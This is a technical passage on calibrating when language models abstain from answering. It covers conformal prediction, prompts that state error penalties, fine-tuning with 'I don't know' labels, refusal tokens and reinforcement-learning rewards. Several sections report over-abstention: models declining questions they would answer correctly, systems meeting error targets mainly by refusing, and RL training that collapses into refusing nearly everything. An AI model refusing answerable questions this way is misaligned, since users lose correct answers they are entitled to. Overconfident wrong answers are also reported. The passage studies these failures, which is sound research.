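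| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Errors among answers given | Questions answered | Calibrations that found no threshold | Pays if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 4.0% | 62% | 0 of 100 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 4.2% | 72% | 0 of 100 | 2.3 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 3.9% | 67% | 0 of 100 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 3.8% | 24% | 34 of 100 | 3.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 5.7% | 30% | 99 of 100 | – |

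Per 100 questions, Qwen2.5-14B avoided about 6 errors and lost about 32 correct answers. A developer who picks a 5% target because it sounds safe is therefore, perhaps without noticing, treating an error as at least five times as bad as a correct answer is good. It is better to start from L and check how many correct answers are lost at each target.

Dong and Shinnou also tried Hoeffding's limit, a simple formula that adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of answers and δ is the permitted chance of a false claim. At δ = 5%, it takes 600 answers with no errors to support the claim that the error rate is under 5%, about ten times as many as the exact limit requires. For six of the seven models on TriviaQA, none of the 100 calibrations with Hoeffding's limit produced a threshold for a 5% target.

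The guarantee counts a failed calibration as a success, because a system that never answers makes no errors. It doesn't establish how often the thresholds that CIC finds meet the error target. When most calibrations fail, the few that succeed tend to do so by luck. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna-13B had 14 successful calibrations for a 5% target. On average, the resulting systems answered 4% of the questions and got 5.5% of those wrong. A developer whose calibration barely succeeds should test the threshold again on fresh questions.

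The experiments don't quite test the theorem either. The proof divides δ by the number of thresholds, but the experiments use the full δ for each one. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, but their printed algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes.

They also report average error rates rather than how often the rate exceeded the target. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA with a 10% target, the average was 9.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about one split in eight exceeded 10%. Some of that is chance variation in the half used for testing, so it doesn't refute the guarantee. Nor is an average below the target enough to confirm it.

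### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a calibration set to give error guarantees without assuming the model is good. In its basic form, it returns a set of candidate answers instead of one. It first scores each candidate, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gives it, so that a lower score means the answer fits the question better.

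For each of n calibration questions, the program records the score of the correct answer. The correct answer to a new question also has a score, but it is unknown. If the n + 1 questions are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order, the unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is among the k lowest is therefore k/(n + 1), or more if there are ties.

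To include the correct answer at least 90% of the time, the program sets its threshold at the kth-lowest calibration score, where n is the number of calibration questions and k is the smallest whole number for which k/(n + 1) is at least 0.9. With 19 questions, k is 18. If the 18th-lowest score is 0.85, the program returns every candidate with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%. For a multiple-choice question whose options have probabilities of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, it returns the first two. If one option has a probability of 96%, it returns only that option.

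A poor model or too few calibration questions will make the sets larger, but neither breaks the guarantee. With nine calibration questions and a 95% target, k would have to be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the program has to return every option.

The guaranteed 90% is an average over prediction sets of all sizes. Suppose half of all questions get a set with one answer, which is right 80% of the time, and the other half get large sets that always include the right answer. The sets then contain the right answer 90% of the time, but a system that answered only when the set had one member would be wrong on 20% of the questions it answered.

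### Sets of sampled answers

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling, because a program can't score every possible sentence. The program draws answers one at a time, discards any that score too low on quality or are too similar to one already in the set, and stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. If each sample independently had a 30% chance of being right, seven samples would include a right answer about 92% of the time. Real samples repeat mistakes, so the program needs a calibration set to choose the three thresholds.

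The program tests combinations of thresholds in a fixed order, which it chooses using a separate set of questions. The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration questions, the system will return a set containing an acceptable answer for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new questions. The basic conformal guarantee is a single probability averaged over both calibration sets and new questions.

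Quach and colleagues tested this on trivia questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports, with at most 20 samples per question. Averaged over 100 trials, the share of sets without an acceptable answer never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets less than half the size of those from a rule that only counted samples.

A set can meet the target and still be hard to use. For one news story, the program drew 19 summaries and kept eight. Only the last of the eight was acceptable according to the automatic grader, and the reader would still have to find it among the others.

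### When no sampled answer is correct

If none of the 20 samples is right, no set chosen from them can contain the right answer. Quach and colleagues count such a question as a failure during calibration. If failures are too common to meet the target error rate, the procedure correctly returns no thresholds.

Kaur and colleagues handle these questions differently. They group answers with the same meaning and score each group by the negative logarithm of its probability. Their program includes one answer from every group whose score is below the calibration cut-off. According to a footnote, the calibration set contains only groups in which all the answers are correct. Questions with no correct sample therefore don't affect the cut-off, although they state the guarantee for every question.

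Suppose 90% of questions have at least one correct sample, and the developer wants 90% of sets to include a correct answer. Calibrating on correct groups can at best make the program keep about 90% of those groups, so the correct answer appears in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sets. No cut-off could raise this above 90%, so a target of 95% is impossible, but the program doesn't warn the developer. The developer can fix this simply by giving an infinite score to each calibration question without a correct sample. If there are too many such questions, the cut-off becomes infinite, and the developer can see that the target is impossible.

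The results fit this explanation. On TriviaQA, the method met targets of 50 to 80% with smaller sets than Quach and colleagues' method. On CoQA, with GPT-4 or word overlap as the grader, it met targets up to 85% but missed higher ones. It also fell short with an entailment model as the grader. Kaur and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to limited variety in the calibration set. That may contribute, but a larger calibration set would not add correct answers to the samples.

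### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a related method, conformal risk control, to choose between one answer and none. Their program picks the lowest confidence threshold for which

(number of calibration questions answered wrongly + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. The extra 1 treats the new question as if the system will get it wrong. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 5%, the rule allows four wrong answers. With fewer than 19 questions, it has to refuse everything, because even 1/(n + 1) is above 5%. In the experiments, it refused every question with 10 or 15 calibration questions, and only 36 to 89% of them with 20, depending on the score.

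This rule is less strict than an exact 95% limit, which is 9.0% for four errors in 99 questions. Conformal risk control guarantees the target only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, so the threshold chosen from a single set may allow an error rate above α.

The guarantee also counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system refused. A system that answers 30 of 100 questions and gets ten wrong meets a 10% target, although its selective error rate is 33%. The table shows results for the largest calibration sets: 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences (working out from a schedule when somebody could have been somewhere) and 800 for TriviaQA. The match count is the model's count of how many of ten sampled answers agree with the main one. The expected match count is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the model's token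 probabilities. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Questions and target | Score | Refused | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 41% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| | Expected match count | 33% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| | Log-probability | 61% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | – |
| | Expected match count | 65% | 7.1% | 20% |
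| | Log-probability | 54% | 6.2% | 14% |

All six systems met their targets, but some did so mainly by refusing to answer. On TriviaQA, the system that used the match count refused every question. The match count is a whole number from 0 to 10, so the strictest possible cut-off requires all ten samples to match. Presumably the model still got more than 10% of all questions wrong at that cut-off, which would mean it often gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples.

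The expected match count did little better. On TriviaQA, about 20% of the system's answers were wrong whether it refused about 3% of the questions or 65%. Refusing 65% of the questions at random would have met the target just as well.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested variants with a 95% guarantee instead of the average one, but some of the published figures can't come from the printed formulas. With ten calibration questions, one formula gives an upper limit of at least 34%, so with a target of 10% the system should have refused everything. The table for Temporal Sequences instead lists a refusal rate of 0.4%, with 12.3% of questions answered wrongly. These figures are not good evidence for or against that guarantee.

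Conformal risk control relies on the fact that raising the confidence threshold can never add errors to the count. The selective error rate doesn't behave this way, because a higher threshold can remove right answers and leave the wrong ones. Lin (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, adapts the method to this rate by rewriting the condition. A selective error rate of at most α is the same as

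average of (accepted × (wrong − α)) ≤ 0

where "accepted" and "wrong" are 1 or 0 for each question. At α = 5%, each accepted error adds 0.95 and each accepted right answer subtracts 0.05, so 19 right answers offset one error. Raising the threshold can still move this average in either direction, and Lin's guarantee is therefore only asymptotic: it holds in the limit as the calibration set grows, but not for a set of any given size.

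### Mistakes in the grading

These guarantees cover only what the grader marks as an error. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 graded answers from Temporal Sequences by hand. A common word-overlap measure had graded 45 of them incorrectly, and a language model had graded four incorrectly. For those four mistakes, the conformal rule gives (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5%. The true error rate may therefore be up to five percentage points above the measured one, on average, so with a 5% target a user might see up to twice as many errors.

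Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the grader sometimes rejects a right answer, as long as it never accepts a wrong one. These mistaken rejections lead to larger sets or more refusals. A developer who can't check every grade by hand should therefore choose a strict grader, such as one that requires an exact match with a reference answer.

### High error rates on one kind of question

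A system can satisfy an average guarantee and still have a high error rate on one subject. Suppose it answers 900 general questions with 2% errors and 100 questions about drug doses with 30% errors. It makes 18 + 30 = 48 errors in 1,000 answers, or 4.8%, which is within a 5% target. Quach and colleagues warn that their guarantee may not hold for a particular type of input.

The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of question, as Fumera and colleagues did for each type of ground cover. This takes more data. Suppose a developer wants to claim an error rate under 5% for each of five kinds of question, with no more than a 5% chance that any of the claims is false. The developer then has to allow each claim a 1% chance of being false. That requires 90 accepted answers of each kind, all of them correct, or 450 in total, even if the thresholds are fixed in advance. The system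 must also recognize which kind of question it has received.

Dividing the questions further soon leaves too few calibration questions in each group, and no method of this sort can guarantee an error rate for a single question. If a developer has only 30 calibration answers about drug doses, all of them correct, the upper confidence limit on the error rate for that subject is 9.5%, however many general questions the system has answered correctly.

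## Telling the model what a mistake costs

A program that applies a threshold needs a confidence score and a calibration set. Writing the rule into the prompt and letting the model decide when to abstain takes much less work. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared several wordings of such a rule on 12 open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters (four model families, each at three stages of post-training). The table shows the models' average abstention rates on the same 500 trivia questions.

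| Instruction | Sample wording | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question alone | 4% |
| Permission | "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" | 55% |
| Named reply | "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 54% |
| Penalty | "Answer only if you are >75% confident, since mistakes are penalized 3 points" | 24% |
| Threshold | "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" | 20% |
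| Threshold and named reply | The threshold wording, then the named-reply line | 91% |

The penalty prompt adds that a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. The threshold prompt adds that an abstention counts as 75% correct. Both had much less effect than a line simply permitting the model to abstain. Small changes in wording also mattered. Two other versions of the 75% threshold prompt led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and the version with the 35% rate specified "I don't know" as the reply.

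A model can keep guessing even when the prompt allows it to abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* asked a model for a birthday with an instruction that began "If you know", and the model still gave three wrong dates. A high abstention rate doesn't prove that an instruction works either, because the model may be abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly.

### Four leading models with the scoring stated

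Kalai and colleagues call a question an "open rubric" if the prompt states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. They argue that a good model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when they do, so a benchmark no longer has to penalize abstentions. They tested this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

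The researchers first gave each model the questions without any scoring rule, then with the threshold wording from the table at 50%, 75% and 90% (error penalties L of 1, 3 and 9). Another version told the model never to abstain (L = 0). They ran every version with and without their two-answer check, which makes the model abstain if its two answers disagree.

When models weren't told the scoring, the check lost some correct answers but avoided more errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, it lost 10 correct answers and avoided 19 errors per 100 questions, so if abstaining carries no penalty, the check raises the score when L is above 10/19, or 0.53. The table lists this break-even penalty for each model, followed by the scores per 100 questions at L = 1.

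| Model | Check pays if L is above | Neither | Check only | Stated scoring only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 43 | 52 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 5 | 28 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.41 | 2 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Telling the models how they would be scored raised all four scores. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it helped as much as the check did, with half as many answers. The check was clearly better for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Combining the two worked best for every model.

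When the scoring was stated, the check also raised scores at every other penalty, including zero. At L = 0, however, the prompt forbade abstaining, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore have a reason to adopt the L = 0 version, but that version doesn't prevent errors by abstaining.

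With the rule stated but without the check, all four models scored below zero at the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, so a system that never answers would have done better. The next table compares these scores, which Moon lists by model, with what the models' answers would have earned when the questions came without the rule. The latter, in the "unstated" columns, are calculated from rounded figures. All scores are per 100 questions.

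| Model | L = 3, unstated | L = 3, stated | L = 9, unstated | L = 9, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −13 | −5 | −180 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | −83 | −31 | −350 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | −92 | −17 | −370 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −53 | −20 | −230 | −101 |

The scores at L = 9 also give a range for how many wrong answers each model gave. GPT-5's score of −134 is its number of correct answers minus nine times its number of wrong ones. That requires 15 wrong answers if it got none right, and 20 if it got 50 right, as it did when the prompt told it always to guess. So it gave roughly 15 to 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 44 when the scoring was unstated. The same calculation gives 13 to 19 for Grok 4 (down from 47), 11 to 16 for Claude Opus 4.5 (down from 30) and 17 to 25 for Gemini 3 Pro (down from 28).

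The four models therefore responded to the stakes, and three of them cut their errors by about half or more. But at a 90% threshold, a model needs at least nine right answers for each wrong one to avoid a negative score, and none came close. Kalai and colleagues read the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence.

It is easier to switch abstention off. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly all of SimpleQA. Its accuracy was 4.6 percentage points below o4-mini's when the prompt contained only the question, but 1.6 points above it when the prompt told both models never to abstain.

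### Raising the penalty to 100

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, barely responded to the stakes. The stated scores in their test, RiskEval, were one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (128 questions), a school maths test (128) and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

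The models were also prompted for a confidence percentage, but weren't given the threshold that the penalty implies, which is 99% at L = 100. Their abstention rates nevertheless stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose, and so did their confidence percentages. Adding an instruction to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low, changed almost nothing.

Wang and colleagues divide each score by 1 + L, which keeps it between −1 and 1. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini scored −0.54 on this scale, so it must have given at least 54 wrong answers per 100 questions. Only 26% of its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied.

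The researchers then let a program decide whether to answer by comparing the stated percentage with L/(1 + L). On the same questions and penalties, this raised the scores of all ten models, by 0.31 to 0.69. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09. But every model still scored below zero, the score for never answering, because the program used the percentages without recalibrating them. Gemini 3 Flash's stated percentages, for example, averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 50%.

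### Does the number in the prompt matter?

Moon's main experiment separates the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. If a model follows the rule, and its confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the rule, then raising the threshold should never make it abstain less often. It should also never decline a question at a 75% threshold and answer it at 90%.

The 12 small models failed both tests. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered their abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. When the prompt also contained the "I abstain" line, the rate stayed at about 92%, changing by less than one point. Without that line, the models made inconsistent decisions, such as abstaining at 75% but answering at 90%, on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%.

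One possible reason is that the models have no usable estimate of p. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers and a probability that the answer was correct, then asked whether to give the answer. If that probability is 80%, the model should give the answer at a 50% threshold and withhold it at a 90% threshold. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

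Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters), did better on this task, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But with the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on real questions by only about three points. A model that can apply the rule to a probability it is given may still not apply it to its own answers.

The "I abstain" line acts like a fixed, very strict threshold. With it, the small models answered 7 to 9% of the questions and got 81 to 84% of those right, regardless of the threshold in the prompt. The table compares these results with those of a program that used the "True" or "False" self-check, recalibrated on questions from the same sets. Scores are per 100 questions at the penalty that matches each threshold.

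| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Answered, program | Score, "I abstain" line | Score, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (L = 1) | 7% | 46% | 5 | 18 |
| 75% (L = 3) | 9% | 17% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% (L = 9) | 8% | 4% | −5 | 1 |

The program's advantage is clearest at 50%, where the prompt leads the model to withhold many answers worth giving. At 75%, the difference is too small to be sure of. The program also depends on suitable calibration questions. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts, it scored worse at 75% than never answering would have.

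### Payoffs combined with a confidence percentage

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) report better results from a longer prompt. It asks for a confidence percentage, announces scores of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, and adds five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, which means when p is above 70%.

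They also checked whether the model's withheld answers would have been right, by prompting it for a best guess after every abstention. The table gives results on PopQA. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show the score per 100 questions when an abstention is worth nothing and when it is worth the announced 0.4.

| Model and prompt | Answered | Wrong, of answers given | Score, abstaining worth 0 | Score, abstaining worth 0.4 |
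|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain question | 97% | 53% | −6 | −5 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 16 | 45 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 16 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain question | 99.9% | 44% | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 33% | 25 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 25 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain question | 96% | 68% | −35 | −34 |
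| Llama-3-8B, "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12% | 0 | 40 |
| Llama-3-8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | −1 | 21 |
| Never answers | 0% | – | 0 | 40 |

Both kinds of prompt are much better than the plain question. The simple permission made GPT-5 mini withhold 53% of the answers it would have got right, while I-CALM made it withhold 19%. Llama-3-8B refused almost every question when given permission. I-CALM reduces over-abstention but also lets more errors through. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini gave about 14 more right answers and 14 more wrong ones per 100 questions than with permission. At L = 1, this tradeoff is worthwhile only if a refusal does some harm.

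Under the payoffs that I-CALM announced, all three models scored lower than they would have by never answering. They got 32 to 52% of their answers wrong, whereas a model that followed the 70% threshold with accurate confidence would have got fewer than 30% wrong.

Removing the request for a percentage from the prompt cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%. Removing the payoffs instead raised it to 76%, and removing the principles raised it to 68%, with more errors among the answers in both cases. The percentages can also be used without the payoffs or principles. At the same coverage, a program that kept only GPT-5 mini's most confident answers had a selective error rate of 32%, compared with 36% for I-CALM. I-CALM had the lower error rate for Gemini, by less than one percentage point, and for Llama, by about six.

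Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. Raising the error penalty from 1 to 100 should have stopped nearly all answers, but the share of wrong answers the model withheld stayed at about 48%. Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 increased that share to 78%. A correct answer still earned only 1, so the model should never have answered, yet it gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right. Announced payoffs can make a model more cautious, but they don't set the confidence threshold at which it answers.

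### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. I-CALM's prompt does well compared with a plain question, while RiskEval and Moon's experiment measure models against a rule they should follow. Comparing each prompt with a system that never answers brings the results much closer together.

| Study | Models and questions | Effect of raising the stakes | Score compared with never answering |
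|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four leading models, SimpleQA | More abstention | Higher at L = 1, lower at L = 3 and 9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models, Humanity's Last Exam | Almost none | Lower at L = 10 and above |
| Moon | 12 small models, trivia | Slightly less abstention | Lower at L = 3 |
| Zong and colleagues | Three models, PopQA | None for the penalty, more abstention for the reward | Lower at the announced payoffs |

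The studies still differ on whether models respond to the size of the stakes at all. This doesn't seem to be because some prompts state a penalty and others a threshold. Kalai and colleagues got similar results from both in a small comparison, and Moon's models abstained on 24% of questions with one and 20% with the other. RiskEval's prompt includes "Provide your best answer", which may make models more likely to answer, but nobody has tested the prompt without those words.

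Model size probably explains some of the difference. Moon tested no models above 32 billion parameters, and cites another experiment in which GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose. GPT-4o's abstention rate was still badly off, though, at 47% of questions with a threshold of 10%. Size can't be the only reason, because most of RiskEval's models are commercial or large open models.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that how often a model declines also depends on the questions. Without any scoring rule, it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions but only 3% of PopQA questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got more than half the questions wrong despite penalties of 10 or more. A model may decline more readily when it has to recall an obscure name than when it has reasoned to an answer. These studies can't confirm that, because they changed the questions and the prompts together.

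### Checking a prompt on one's own questions

A developer can rely on a prompt to switch abstention off, and usually to make a model more cautious. These experiments give no reason to expect that writing "90%" will produce answers that are 90% right. The models on sale now are newer than the commercial ones tested here and may follow such rules better, so it is worth measuring. A test needs a few hundred questions with known answers and four steps:

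1. Ask every question without a rule, with a line of permission, and with thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.
2. After each abstention, ask for a best guess, and count how many of the guesses are right.
3. Count the questions that the model declines at one threshold but answers at a higher one.
4. Score each prompt at the product's own L and a, and compare it with never answering and with a threshold applied by a program.

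The third step needs a baseline, because sampling can change a decision even when the prompt stays the same. Moon asked the final OLMo 3 model 100 questions five times each at a 75% threshold, and the model made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them. Running the same prompt twice shows how many reversals to expect by chance.

Abstentions are hard to count accurately. For three of Moon's four model families, a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions, although a language-model grader found some. Requiring a fixed reply makes abstentions easy to count, but it can also make a model refuse nearly everything, as happened with the "I abstain" line. The developer should also test the product's complete prompt, because other instructions can change how often the model abstains. In Moon's experiment, asking for a reply of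 only a few words cut abstention at the 75% threshold from 20% to 9%.

In an invented example, a model with no rule about when to decline answers all 300 test questions, getting 180 right and 120 wrong. With a 75% confidence threshold in the prompt, it gets 150 right and 40 wrong and declines 110. Its best guesses would have been right on 30 of those 110, so the threshold avoids 80 errors and loses 30 correct answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the threshold raises the score when L is above 0.375. At L = 3, the model scores 150 − 120 = 30 points with the threshold, compared with −180 without it and zero for never answering. Suppose instead that the model answers every question and states its confidence, and a program keeps the 190 most confident answers, of which 160 are right. The score is then 160 − 90 = 70 points for the same number of answers,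 so the developer should ask the model for its confidence and let the program decide which answers to keep.

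## Training a model to know when to abstain

Unlike prompting, training changes a model's weights, so the model can learn to abstain more selectively without special instructions. This requires labelled questions and computing time. Developers either show the model examples of when to abstain or reward it according to how its decisions turn out.

### Relabelling what the model gets wrong

The simplest method is to ask the model questions with known answers, replace the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model gets it wrong, and fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) on the result. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning, a well-known early method, in this form. The original version in *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) instead keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am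 sure" if the model got the question right or "I am unsure" if it got it wrong. The probabilities of the answer and of the word "sure" then give a confidence score.

Zhang and colleagues tested models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. They ranked each model's answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is the accuracy of the top-ranked answers, averaged over all cut-offs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-13B scored 69% with R-Tuning, compared with 52% after ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects left out of training, it scored 77%, compared with 67%. But on new subjects in another test, LLaMA-7B scored 75% with R-Tuning and 78% without it.

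One attempt at a question is a crude test of whether a model can answer it reliably, because a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and the method then labels the question "sure". Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that samples ten answers to each question, calculates their entropy and labels the most uncertain half of the questions "unsure". This version generally gave higher average precision, though it would label a question "sure" if the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

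The "I don't know" labels also become outdated, because fine-tuning changes which questions the model gets right. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on the questions it already answered best. The model then improved on 69% of the questions where its correctness score had been below 0.5. Labelling those questions "I don't know" beforehand would have trained the model to decline some that it was becoming able to answer. The paper identifies this as a significant cause of over-abstention. Developers could reduce the problem by running a trial round of training and retesting the questions before assigning the labels.

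### Refusal tokens

Fine-tuning on relabelled questions sets how often the model abstains, and changing that rate usually means retraining on a different mix of examples. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) avoid this by adding two special tokens to the vocabulary. In the training data, one comes before every refusal and the other before every ordinary reply. The program then checks the probability of the refusal token at the start of each new reply. If it exceeds a threshold, the program inserts the token, and the model usually then refuses. The developer can change how often the model refuses by moving the threshold, without retraining.

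Researchers trained Llama-3 8B on about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 near misses, questions that resemble the refused ones but should be answered. When the data included the near misses, training with the tokens gave a better trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals than training without the tokens.

The refusals covered five categories, including unsafe requests and questions with missing information. With a separate token for each category, a developer can make the model abstain less often without making it accept more unsafe requests. But the labels depended on the type of question, not on whether the model knew the answer, so a token's probability is a poor substitute for p, the chance that a factual answer is correct.

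When a model has to learn both safety refusals and abstention, the order of training can matter. Son and colleagues found that teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced general ability and the accuracy of factual answers, while teaching abstention first preserved both.

### Rewarding answers and abstentions

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The program scores new replies throughout training, so the labels stay current as the model changes.

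If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, the best policy is again to answer only when p, the probability of being correct, is above t = L/(1 + L). Training with L = 3 therefore teaches a single threshold of 75%. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train one model to follow any threshold. They drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt and set L to match. But the model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold, and the model abstained too often even at a threshold of zero.

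*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to GRPO, the training algorithm. GRPO takes a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has six abstentions and two wrong answers. The rewards are 0 and −1 if the penalty L is 1, and 0 and −9 if L is 9. After the division, each abstention gets +0.58 and each wrong answer −1.73 in both cases. The size of the penalty has no effect in any group with only two different rewards. Groups with a single reward provide no training signal, and few groups contained all three rewards, for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

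He and colleagues still subtract the average but don't divide, so an error at L = 9 has nine times the effect of one at L = 1. However, at a threshold of 99%, L is 99, and a few such questions could dominate training. They therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)^b and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. This doesn't change how confident the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

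The resulting model, based on Qwen3-4B, responded to the threshold in the prompt. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% threshold.

### Collapse into refusing everything

A penalty for errors can also train a model to refuse everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen when the model's average accuracy is below the threshold, so that answering every question loses points.

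Suppose L is 4.5, which makes the threshold 82%, and the model has a 90% chance of answering half the questions correctly and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4, so the model should answer only the easy half. But if training mostly adjusts a general tendency to answer all questions, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the model answers fewer of both. Its average reward rises from about −1.5 to zero, so the training curve shows improvement even as the model stops answering easy questions.

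Recovery is slow. Let r be the chance that the model answers a question and v the log-odds of r. The push on v is proportional to

r(1 − r) × [p − (1 − p)L − β(v − v₀)]

The last term comes from a penalty of strength β, commonly used to keep a model close to its original version, where v was v₀. The factor r(1 − r) multiplies both the reward and the penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. Training therefore gives a model that almost never answers almost no push to start answering again, even on questions it would get right.

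Che and colleagues produced this collapse into abstaining in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked the model on 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data. Within ten training steps, the median chance that it would answer one fell from 100% to below 1%. When made to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 100%. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, kept abstaining for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the easy questions.

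Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem when the model rarely answers. Each group then contains at most one answer, and the division keeps only the sign of that answer's reward, so every penalty has the same effect as L = 1. With L = 4.5, the algorithm would push the model to answer questions it has a 50 to 82% chance of getting right, even though the penalty should discourage answering them.

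A developer can lower the risk of runaway refusal by including enough questions that the model gets right, or by keeping the penalty low. Che and colleagues note that two earlier projects trained with L = 1 and avoided the problem. He and colleagues gave a tenth of their training questions a threshold of zero and spread the thresholds for the rest evenly up to 90%. Answering must often have earned more reward than abstaining, which may be why their model didn't collapse. Throwing out groups in which every reply is an abstention doesn't help, because those groups already had no effect on the reward signal.

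Che and colleagues recommend not training the model to abstain. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a program applies a confidence threshold after deployment.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already developed a reward for this. Their method is called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence q. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

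y − (q − y)²

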